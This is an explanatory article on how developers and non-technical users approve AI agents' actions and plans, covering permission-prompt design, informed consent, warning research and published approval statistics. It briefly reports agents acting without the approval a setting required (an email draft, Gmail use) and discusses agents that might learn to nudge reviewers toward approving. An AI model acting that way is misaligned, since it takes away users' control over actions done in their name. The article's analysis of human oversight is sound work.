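# How people approve the actions and plans of AI agents: developers at the terminal and non-technical users

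## What a person is asked to approve

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. Besides answering questions about a spreadsheet, as a chatbot can, an agent can open the spreadsheet, change it and send it to someone. A tool call is a single operation that the agent asks a tool to perform, such as running a command or sending a message. Some tool calls delete things, spend money or reach other people, so many agents stop at certain points to ask a person for permission.

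A permission prompt is a request to allow or deny one action before it runs. In a plan review, the agent lists its intended steps before it starts, and the person can edit, approve or reject the list. Many products also show a trace, which is a step-by-step account of what the agent did, with the agent's explanations and sometimes screenshots. An audit trail is a record of actions and their effects that the user can search and check long after the work has finished.

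Many of the best-known agents are tools for programmers, and some run in a terminal. A terminal is a window where the user types instructions, called commands, and the computer replies, all in text. It has no buttons and usually no undo. Developers read commands every working day, but a non-technical user (a person without a professional software background) may never have seen one.

### One task, shown three ways

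The following example is invented. The owner of a small bakery keeps her customers in a file named `customers.csv`, a plain table with one customer per row. She asks an agent to remove the duplicates from the list and to email everyone the new prices. The agent writes a short program for the first part of the job, then stops. In a terminal its request might look like this:

```
python3 clean.py --in-place customers.csv
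Do you want to proceed?   Yes / No
```

A developer can interpret each part of the command. `python3` runs a Python program, `clean.py` is the file containing that program, and `customers.csv` is the file it will work on. By convention, `--in-place` means that the result goes back into the same file. So the developer can infer that the script will overwrite the original list, and that the original will be lost unless someone has made a copy.

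The developer also knows that the screen doesn't show the contents of the script. `clean.py` might treat two rows as duplicates only when every field matches, or whenever the surnames match. It might also drop every customer without a phone number, which would be overreach, meaning an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. The agent wrote the script, so it also decided what `--in-place` does. A careful developer would open `clean.py` before answering. The owner recognises "customers" and can perhaps guess at "clean", but she has no way of knowing that `--in-place` is the part that matters.

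A plain-language version of the same request could read:

> The assistant wants to remove duplicate entries from your customer list. Allow?

The owner can now see that the action matches her request. But the sentence leaves out whether the original list survives, which the developer could tell from the command. A second plain sentence, such as "This replaces your current list and keeps no copy," would fit on the same screen. If the agent writes that sentence, though, the owner is relying on the agent's account of its own script.

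The agent could instead have shown a plan before doing anything:

1. Open the customer list and find duplicate entries.
2. Remove the duplicates and save the list.
3. Write an email with the new prices.
4. Send the email to every customer on the list.
5. Report how many emails went out.

The owner is in some respects the better reviewer here. She knows that the café on the corner has two entries because it has two delivery addresses. She also knows that wholesale customers pay different prices, so step 4 would send them the wrong ones. And she can see that the email will go out before she has read it. A developer from outside the bakery wouldn't know about the café or the wholesale prices, but would be more likely to question "save the list", which could mean a new file or the old one. Neither of them can tell which rows will disappear, because the plan doesn't specify which command the agent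 will run at step 2.

### The choices behind a prompt

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) has the fullest inventory of the design decisions behind these versions. The survey catalogued 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026. For the products it relied on public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so its counts miss anything a company left undocumented.

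In most of the surveyed products with approvals during the work, the person approves a single command or call. Some products show a change to a file as a diff, which compares the old and new versions and marks the changed lines. A diff might be the most useful display for the bakery owner, since she could see which customers the script would remove, but the agent would first have to run the script on a copy of the data. Approval of whole plans is rarer in the survey. Its product example is Devin, a coding agent that presents a plan for review and later presents the finished code for a separate review. A plan usually appears as a list, but it can also be shown as a plan graph, with boxes for steps and lines for their order.

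A person can also approve a standing rule, often without meaning to. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows a prompt for the command `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. Besides yes and no, the prompt offers "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" and an option to approve and switch to automatic review. The asterisk stands for any text. Claude Code saves the rule in a settings file and applies it in later sessions on the same project. In the bakery example, a similar rule, `python3 clean.py *`, would let the script run on any file. It would still apply after the agent had rewritten `clean.py`, because these rules match only the text of the command. Anthropic offers the "don't ask again" answer only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, but this covers only the command's wording, and the person still has to find out what the script does.

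The answers a person can give matter as much as what the person is asked to approve. Wang and colleagues found that products most commonly offer yes, no and some way to make the yes permanent. LangChain, a framework for building agents, also lets the person edit the action before approving it. That suits a developer, who could change the command so that it writes to a new file. The owner would do better to answer in ordinary words, and Claude Code accepts a comment with either yes or no on most prompts. Anthropic explains that after a yes, Claude Code runs the action first and delivers the comment afterwards, so "Yes, but keep a copy" would reach the agent once the old list was gone. Someone who wants to consent on a condition has to answer no and put the condition in the comment, which the agent then receives as the reason for the refusal. An agent can also stop at a decision point and have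 the user choose between real alternatives, such as merging the café's two entries or keeping both.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a Claude Code user can send a plan back with changes, rewrite it in a text editor, or approve it in one of two ways. The type of approval determines how closely the user will supervise the steps. With one, later actions are reviewed automatically where that is available, and with the other, Claude Code asks before each edit.

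Approval prompts also differ in how much information they show. Wang and colleagues rank lowest the prompts that read "Allow this action?" without context, which they attribute to ChatGPT Actions and to the default setting of Manus, a general-purpose agent. Next are prompts that show the raw text of the command, which in their view lets technical users judge the action but typically not other people. The bakery example is consistent with this view, but the surveyors ran no user studies to test it. Richer displays add an explanation of the risk, a diff, or a summary that the reader can expand. The survey also found that diffs and plans accompany the less common kinds of approval, while the everyday prompt about a single command tends to show the least information. Claude Code's current prompt adds a little by placing a short description ("Run the test suite") above the command. A similar description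 would show the bakery owner the purpose of the script, but not the overwriting.

The last decision is when to ask. A product can ask before every action, only when an action matches a list of dangerous patterns, or when software estimates that the risk is high. Several coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, run actions freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and ask only when an action would reach outside it. Asking less often somewhat reduces approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many similar prompts, but users are then never asked about harmful actions that don't trigger a prompt.

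*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a description of a platform for scientific computing, clearly describes such a rule. The platform has three levels: at "assist" the agent only proposes changes, at "approve" it acts but must ask about certain things, and at "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. Under "approve", the agent doesn't need permission to read files or to edit those inside the user's own project and data folders. It must always ask before submitting a computing job. It must also ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because that could change its own permission settings. In the bakery example, the agent could overwrite `customers.csv` in the data folder without asking. The rule protects the computer and its settings well enough, but it gives much less protection to valuable files inside the permitted folders.

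### What products combine

Wang and colleagues sorted every mechanism they found into five categories, according to how a person takes part in keeping the agent within bounds.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Papers | Products (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Limits the files, tools and networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Runtime approval | Allows or denies actions during the work | 5 | 15 |
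| Policy specification | Writes rules in advance | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labelling | Marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Nothing further; software compares actions with the original request | 5 | 0 |

The survey in places calls runtime approval the most widely deployed mechanism, but by its own count, one more product uses scope configuration. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each combine all three of the mechanisms that products use. Combining them makes sense because a well-chosen scope reduces the number of approval requests, and those requests let users catch some of the actions that a badly chosen scope would allow. But each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and the survey found that users rarely narrow it again. It also counted only two systems with any support for narrowing, a figure that looks too low or out of date, since Anthropic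 describes a dialog in which a Claude Code user can remove rules while the agent is working.

More broadly, Wang and colleagues conclude from the table that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. That conclusion quickly became dated. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, Claude Code sessions now normally start in a mode where a second model, instead of the person, reviews actions, although rules that require asking the person still apply.

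Their finding about who can write effective rules has held up better. End users mostly write rules in ordinary language and depend on the model to follow them, while developers write rules that separate software enforces. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where instructions in a prompt influence what the model tries to do, but only permission rules and settings change what the program allows. If the bakery owner types "never email anyone before I have read the message", she depends on the model to comply, whereas a developer could block the email tool.

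Companies try to close this gap with simpler settings in products for a general audience. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents by hand in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered the plain labels "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. Yet with "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked first.

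ChatGPT's chat mode, by contrast, required approval for every action that a permission covered and offered no way to approve in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no such permission settings and used Gmail without the approval that chat mode required. The bakery owner could be asked to approve every email step or none, depending on which mode she had opened. These products change often, and Michael and Roesner could observe them but not inspect their software.

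### Controls around the prompt

The screen usually has other controls besides a prompt or a plan. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems, including research prototypes, and groups their interface elements into six patterns that regulators might one day require.

The most familiar pattern shows the user the agent's reasoning, plans and actions in sequence, and some systems let the user edit the plan before the agent carries it out. The value of this display depends on whether the reasoning shown matches the process that produced the action, and too much detail can hide the step that matters. A related pattern lets the user take back control by interrupting the agent or doing part of the work. In Cocoa, a research prototype, the user can assign each step of a plan to the agent or to herself, so the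 bakery owner could choose to send the emails herself. Interruption is hard to design because the product has to deal with a half-finished job, for example if she presses stop after 150 of 400 emails.

Some agents have a watch mode for sensitive sites such as banking and email, where the user must supervise directly and the agent collects less information from the screen. Feng and colleagues caution that a person can watch without paying attention. Customizable rules let users decide when the agent must ask for approval, but the agent may misread a vague rule, and it might also learn to nudge people towards approving.

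The two remaining patterns cover information that rarely appears in permission prompts. An agent's memory holds preferences it has inferred from earlier work, and a wrong one ("she does not need backups") could affect every later task without the user ever being asked about it. Feng and colleagues want users to be able to find, correct and delete such entries easily. For agents that control a terminal or a whole computer, they recommend that the interface show that the agent is working in a sandbox and whether the sandbox is still sound, including details such as its age and any sign of leakage. Many of the systems showed the sandbox, but few showed its condition. Feng and colleagues would have regulators start with reporting on the sandbox's condition, because companies have much weaker commercial reasons to provide it than to display an agent's reasoning.

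## When approval is a real decision: the theory

A person can press "Yes" without deciding anything. The same problem arose in medicine long before it did in software, because patients sign forms that they haven't read or can't follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the doctrine became dominant in medicine during the twentieth century and replaced an older ethos in which patients trusted the doctor to know best. The literature on the doctrine explains in detail what a decision involves beyond a signature.

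### The conditions of consent

Bioethicists often break informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Informed Consent*, which gives this list, also cites polls in which most American physicians took the term to mean a signed form or a disclosure. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp traced this kind of confusion to the term's two senses. In the first, a person intentionally authorizes something, with substantial understanding and without others controlling her choice. In the second, she satisfies an institution's rules, for instance by signing the right form. A click on "Yes" always gives consent in the second sense, but whether it also gives consent in the first depends on what the person understood and intended.

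Whoever asks for approval has a duty to disclose what it involves. Bromwich and Millum (2013) begin with a case from 1963, when researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained. The bakery's plain-language prompt has the same flaw on a far smaller scale, because it leaves out the overwriting.

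*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* states that the person who answers a request for consent must understand what she is authorizing. Bromwich and Millum argue that her consent can be valid even if she doesn't understand everything the other side ought to disclose. On that view, the agent should disclose a good deal about `clean.py`, but the owner could validly consent without knowing what Python is. She would still need to understand that rows will disappear from her only copy of the list. Her ignorance of programming also doesn't make her incompetent in the bioethical sense, which means lacking the capacity to make this kind of decision at all.

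An approval isn't voluntary when someone else controls the choice. The owner isn't coerced merely because she wants the emails out by tonight. But if she needs the duplicates gone and the product offers only "Allow everything" or "Cancel the whole job", she has to accept the mass email to get the clean list, even though the work doesn't require doing both.

The last condition, authorization, concerns what the "Yes" covers. If the owner presses it only to dismiss the prompt, she hasn't authorized anything in Faden and Beauchamp's fuller sense. If she presses "Yes, and don't ask again" while thinking only of today's list, she has authorized one run of the script, but the software has recorded permission for all later runs too.

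A high rate of agreement is compatible with very little understanding, as an experiment on privacy policies shows. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents scrolled through the app's privacy policy in one of six designs, answered six questions about it and decided whether to consent. In three of the designs, parents could consent whatever their score, and 97.3% of those who got fewer than five answers right did so. The decision was imaginary and the quiz tested memory, so this figure doesn't measure how many parents would sign away something they cared about.

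### Two ways to fail

Approval can fail because the person does not look, or because she looks but does not understand what she sees. Research on warnings has long separated these two failures. In the safety researcher Michael Wogalter's model, a person processes a warning in steps, from attention through comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behaviour, and a failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) used this model to study a screen that millions of people had to accept before installing an app on an Android phone. The screen listed everything the app would be able to do, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel.

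The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a laboratory, without revealing that the study was about security. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions, according to the survey answers and the researchers' observations. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could classify, ten didn't know the permissions list existed. Another ten knew about it but didn't look this time, and three of those volunteered that they used to look and had stopped.

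That last group illustrates habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they see often and that rarely matters. Around 90% of apps triggered a permission warning. One woman said the location permission had once concerned her, but her concern faded because so many of her apps requested it. The equivalent in agent products is approval fatigue.

Habits formed on one kind of dialog can carry over to another. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed twelve variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users consented less often when the wording was polite or the buttons presented the decision as voluntary. They accepted more readily when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the help page to separate considered answers from reflexive ones. They inferred that years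 of compulsory licence screens had trained users to accept any dialog that looked like one. If they are right, a developer may bring a habit of accepting to an agent's first permission prompt.

People also seem to answer cookie notices on websites without much thought. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), most participants agreed to every request, apparently by default, and the researchers suggest that daily practice may have hidden the effect of the designs they were testing. Utz and colleagues timed real visitors for *(Un)informed Consent* (2019). Among people who responded within three minutes, the median time was 4 seconds, both for a notice with accept and decline buttons and for one that offered no choice. The median rose to 7 or 8 seconds for notices that listed categories of cookies or individual companies, which is still too short to read much.

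### Warnings that people heed

Despite the findings above, a much larger body of data shows that some people do read dialogs and that designers shouldn't give up on them. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million full-page browser warnings. Malware warnings are for sites that could infect the computer, and phishing warnings are for sites that imitate others to steal passwords. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity, which may mean an attack or only a badly configured server. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

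| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people turned back. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, so few people ignoring them means the warnings worked. The SSL figures are harder to interpret because ignoring a false alarm is not a mistake.

Akhawe and Felt attribute much of the difference between browsers to design, but they also list other causes, and nobody assigned users to browsers at random. Chrome blocked some important sites outright, so people didn't see warnings they would probably have obeyed. This could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers' click-through rates for SSL warnings. Firefox also remembered exceptions, while Chrome did not. Someone who turns back from one suspicious site but clicks through to another on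 nine visits has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

Comparisons within Chrome avoid some of these problems. Its SSL warning named the specific error in the main text, and users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an unknown issuer but 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. In Firefox, which showed the error only in a later dialog, the type of error hardly changed what people did. At least some Chrome users therefore seem to have read the warning. Frequency may also have mattered, since the unknown-issuer error was the most common and people dismissed it fastest. About half of the clicks past it came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

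Extra clicks did little to stop people. Firefox required three clicks to get past an SSL warning, yet about 85% of the people who reached the last dialog confirmed it. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once and then click as many times as they need to. Links to further information had even less effect, since users opened Chrome's "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of SSL warnings. For an agent's permission prompt, this suggests putting the most important fact ("keeps no copy of your current list") in the sentence everyone sees, and showing the prompt rarely enough that it still stands out.

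### Looking without being able to tell

Felt and colleagues also tested whether people understood the Android permissions. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though, and about half of all answers were at least partly correct. Participants also did poorly in the interviews, where the researchers asked each of the 25 whether a particular app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, no better than guessing.

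Many of the mistakes came from people who read the screen but misunderstood it. Android grouped permissions under large headings, and the permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". Respondents were nearly as likely to think it let the app charge their credit card as to think it let the app make calls. Another participant said she knew what the permissions meant "in terms of the face value of the words" but couldn't say what they meant technically.

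Edwin Hutchins, James Hollan and Donald Norman called this kind of distance the gulf of evaluation in their 1985 paper *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*. It is the effort a person needs to work out, from what a system displays, what state the system is in and whether that is what she wanted. (The matching gulf of execution is the effort of turning a wish into commands, which agents largely remove.) Their account was about interpreting a system after it has acted. Answering a permission prompt is harder, because the person has to evaluate an effect that hasn't happened yet.

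They divided the gulf into two distances, and the bakery example has both. Articulatory distance lies between the form of an expression and its meaning. Nothing about the characters `--in-place` suggests loss to someone who hasn't learned the convention. Semantic distance lies between what an expression means and what the person wants to know. "Remove the duplicates and save the list" is plain English, but the owner wants to know whether the café will keep both delivery addresses, and she can't tell from that sentence. Translating commands into plain language shortens the articulatory distance, but the semantic distance remains until the display shows the consequences she cares about, perhaps by listing the rows that would be deleted.

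Technical knowledge doesn't always enable people to understand what they're approving. One participant in Felt and colleagues' study had done some Android programming but still answered the text-message question incorrectly. He didn't know whether texting needed a separate permission, so he couldn't tell what it meant that the list didn't include one. A developer who approves `clean.py` without opening it is in a similar position, although she could read the file first.

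### A hypothesis about who fails how

These findings suggest the hypothesis that developers fail mainly because they don't look at what they are approving. They can usually interpret a command, but they see a great many of them. Non-technical users would instead fail mainly because they can't evaluate what they are approving. The bakery owner sees few commands, but may study each one without understanding it.

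The older studies don't establish this. Akhawe and Felt found that Linux users, whom they took to be more technical on average, clicked through 18.2% of Firefox's malware warnings, against 7.1% for Windows users. In Chrome, Windows users clicked through more often. The study never checked the link between operating system and skill, and a skilled user may also have good reasons to proceed. Android's ordinary users failed in both ways. Each failure can also make the other worse. Someone who has never learned anything from a permission list has little reason to keep reading it, and the survey respondents who reported looking scored somewhat higher than the rest (30.3% against 18.6%).

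A fair test would first make sure that both groups look at the requests, and then measure how well each group tells good requests from bad ones. If developers did well in the test but badly in ordinary work, their problem would be attention. If non-technical users did badly even with plenty of time, forcing them to pause would not fix their confusion. It would count against the hypothesis if developers who read carefully still missed most harmful actions, or if non-technical users caught them once something made them stop.

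### Careful reviewers and strict reviewers

Such a test needs a measure on which people can't score well by refusing everything. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that a reviewer approves, and it can fall simply because people refuse requests they don't understand. Two of the five people who told Felt and colleagues that they had rejected an app over its permissions understood very little of what the permissions meant, and one couldn't describe a single permission correctly. So it helps to also report the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless, wanted requests that the reviewer approves.

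Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of work on radar operators, combines the two into one number, called d′ ("d-prime") or discriminability:

d′ = z(share of bad requests denied) − z(share of good requests denied)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. A reviewer who denies good and bad requests equally often has a d′ of 0, however many she denies. Suppose four reviewers each answer 100 bad requests and 100 good ones.

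| Reviewer | Bad denied | Good denied | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50 | 16 | 50% | 84% | 1 |
| Strict | 84 | 50 | 16% | 50% | 1 |
| Indiscriminate | 84 | 84 | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| Discerning | 84 | 16 | 16% | 84% | 2 |

The last three have the same unsafe approval rate. If a company made its approval prompt more frightening, lenient reviewers might become strict ones. The company could then truthfully report that approvals of harmful actions had fallen from 50% to 16%, but its users would be no better at telling harmful requests from safe ones, and they would now block half of the work they wanted done.

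The formula for d′ assumes, for convenience, that good and bad requests produce impressions of danger that follow two bell curves of equal width, which may be false. A share of exactly 0% or 100% makes z infinite, so researchers have to adjust extreme results. Many studies also include only a few bad requests, so one different answer can change their d′ a lot.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

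Even a discerning reviewer's time costs something. A simple expected-value rule says that a prompt is worth showing when

p × H × L > (1 − p) × F × B + c

Here p is the chance that the action is bad, H is the share of bad actions the reviewer denies, and L is the loss from a bad action that goes through. F is the share of good actions she denies, B is the loss from each such denial, and c is the loss from asking at all.

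Suppose that one clean-up script in a hundred would ruin the customer list, that rebuilding the list would cost the bakery £600, that a wrong denial costs £5 in delay, and that reading the prompt takes 20p worth of the owner's time. If she is the lenient reviewer from the table, the prompt prevents an average of £3.00 in losses (0.01 × 0.5 × £600) and costs about £1.00, so it is worth showing. If she approves almost by reflex and catches only one bad script in fifty, it prevents 12p in losses and costs 20p, so she would be better off without it. The product could also copy the list automatically before every change. The loss from a bad script might then drop to £10, and the same prompt would prevent an average of only 5p in losses for the lenient reviewer.

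The cost c is easy to underestimate because it includes how much each prompt reduces the attention the owner gives to later ones. If a run of trivial questions lowered the owner's H from 0.5 to 0.3, each later prompt about a script like this one would prevent £1.20 less in expected losses, which is a reason to ask less often. In practice nobody knows p or L with much precision, and an average can hide a rare loss that would put the bakery out of business.

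The rule also leaves out part of what consent is for, because it treats the reviewer only as a filter for bad actions. The owner may reasonably want to decide whether a message goes to every customer under her name, even if she would approve 99 out of 100 such messages, because the decision is hers.

### Does oversight wear people out?

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The discussion so far has treated the reviewer's abilities as fixed except for fatigue.

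Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone has to supervise agents while they work, because agents can do damaging and irreversible things, nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, and checking only the finished output misses many errors. But the supervisor is usually also the user, who has a job to finish and more text than she can read, so she falls back on quick rules of thumb. They also describe what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able she is to step in when it fails. They cite studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and lost skills.

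Their most original argument describes a feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate models on signals from users, including approvals. A tired person approves quickly, especially when the explanation is fluent. If developers count that approval as success, training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer even less careful. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as training rewards approval rather than what everyone wants, which is a correct action that somebody has checked.

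The paper reports no new data, and the evidence supports some steps of its argument better than others. The claim about attention is the best supported, since it matches what happened with Android permissions and cookie notices. But the low click-through rates for malware warnings show that people can pay attention when warnings are rare and nearly always right.

Much of the evidence for the claim about skill concerns people who hand a task to AI rather than approve its actions, such as essay writers whose brain activity showed less connectivity while they used a language model. A developer who stops writing code may well lose the ability to judge it, but delegation would be the cause, whether or not she approved each command. Showing fewer prompts could therefore relieve fatigue but would not stop her skill from fading. The argument also fits the bakery owner poorly, because she never had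 the skill to read `--in-place`. Mitchell and colleagues do worry about people who never acquire the expertise they need, but what she knows about her customers comes from running the bakery, and approving prompts is unlikely to erode it.

Mitchell and colleagues rightly call the feedback loop "potential", because it would weaken wherever a developer checked approvals against an independent record of whether the action was correct. They propose looking for it by tracking whether an agent's style becomes smoother or more confident as its user shows signs of fatigue.

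Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both software and workplaces. A product might have the user write down her own view before she sees the agent's. Before reading the plan, the café owner would note that the café needs both entries. The product might also group related actions into a single review, or ask what assumption an approval rests on. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people do some of the work unaided. They could also plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them, which comes close to measuring H directly. They would also need to include harmless requests to distinguish a careful reviewer from a strict one. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

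The evidence for friction, meaning deliberate obstacles that slow people down, is mixed. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with parents, 41.7% reached the threshold on their first attempt when a timed slide recap followed the policy. This was the best first-attempt result of any design, but it was not significantly better than plain text after correction for multiple comparisons. Among parents who failed, reviewed the material and retook the quiz, 66.4% improved, but they had seen which questions they got wrong. Friction seems most promising when it gives people something to learn from.

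Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize. They partly accept that better tools and explanations would help, but doubt that these would be enough, because tired people don't read explanations and explanations can be wrong. They also reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because training on human preferences depends on the judgement that they believe is declining.

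### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The design must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion because a machine made it. The article doesn't require permission prompts or set a standard for how well overseers must perform.

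Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of education and policing, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The duties for the listed purposes were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. An agent built to screen job applicants would fall under Article 14 from December 2027, but the bakery's agent would not.

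## What product records show about approval

Anthropic has published approval rates for Claude Code, whose users mostly write software. It reported in March that users accepted 93% of permission prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, 2026), and in August that they accepted 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude Code presented for approval.

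Between the two posts, the share of permission prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop, and neither post gives the number of prompts or the period its figure covers. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

### What an approval rate leaves open

Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users approve by reflex. But careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose users should refuse ten of every thousand prompts. Three reviewers who each refuse thirty would all have a 97% approval rate, no matter how many of those ten they refuse.

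| Reviewer | Harmful requests denied (of 10) | Harmless requests denied (of 990) | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Middling | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Oblivious | 0 | 30 | 97% |

The approval rate alone is not enough to tell these three apart. Calculating separate approval rates for unsafe and legitimate requests requires knowing which requests were unsafe, and Anthropic's usage counts don't include that.

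Bad requests are probably rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to assess nearly a million tool calls made through the company's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. The sample isn't from Claude Code, and a user may want an irreversible action, but the figure makes a very high approval rate less alarming.

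Other records would be more informative. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that a firm that cites human approval as a safeguard should also report how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject, and the quality of a sample of their decisions. Like Mitchell and colleagues, it also proposes planting errors for reviewers to catch, which the software would block before they took effect. If reviewers approve these errors, the agent is more independent in practice than the firm claims in its policy.

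The 39% rejection rate for plans is ambiguous too. Anthropic labels the option to reject a plan "No, keep planning", and users ordinarily choose it to ask for a change. A developer who prefers a different library gives the same answer as one who has noticed that the plan would delete a database. One task can also produce several rejections. If users eventually approved a plan for every task, a 39% rejection rate would mean about two rejections for every three approvals.

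Still, the figure suggests that these users don't accept every dialog that appears. People may push back more on a plan because they see it before the work starts, or because it is in ordinary language. Self-selection could also explain the gap, since many people who see a plan have switched on the mode that produces one.

### Ways around the prompt

Many users have chosen to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about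 five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either run Claude Code with its prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. In this figure, someone who once silenced the prompt for `npm test` counts the same as someone who never sees a prompt. Finally, 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off, but a small group of people who start many sessions could account for much of that total.

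The 97% approval rate barely reflects sessions without prompts, so it leaves out much of the work in which users exercised the least control. Turning prompts off can be sensible, for instance when the agent works on a disposable copy inside a sandbox, but Anthropic does not report how many of these sessions had that protection.

### What changes with experience

The February study compared Claude Code users by the number of sessions they had behind them. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well. New users stopped the agent in 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

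Anthropic interprets this as users changing their method with experience, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The data fit that interpretation, but they also fit others. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The default settings at the time also started everyone on manual approval, so part of the increase in automatic approval reflects that starting point. Users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and came out on 18 February 2026, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day, and they may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

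Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than supervision. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, the largest group (32%) was users supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The bakery owner can't test an email that has already reached her customers, but developers can test and compare software before release, which Anthropic says makes software unusually easy to supervise in this way.

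Claude Code also stopped on its own. In a sample of these stops, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while only 11% were to request approval or confirmation. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not have asked these questions at the right moments.

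Data from outside Anthropic only partly match this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agents in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners, but the agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

The developers also pushed back in a further 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A language model classified the turns, after the researchers had tested it against human labels. These volunteers are not Anthropic's whole user base, but they often objected once they could see what the agent had produced, so a high approval rate for commands needn't mean that people are happy with the results.

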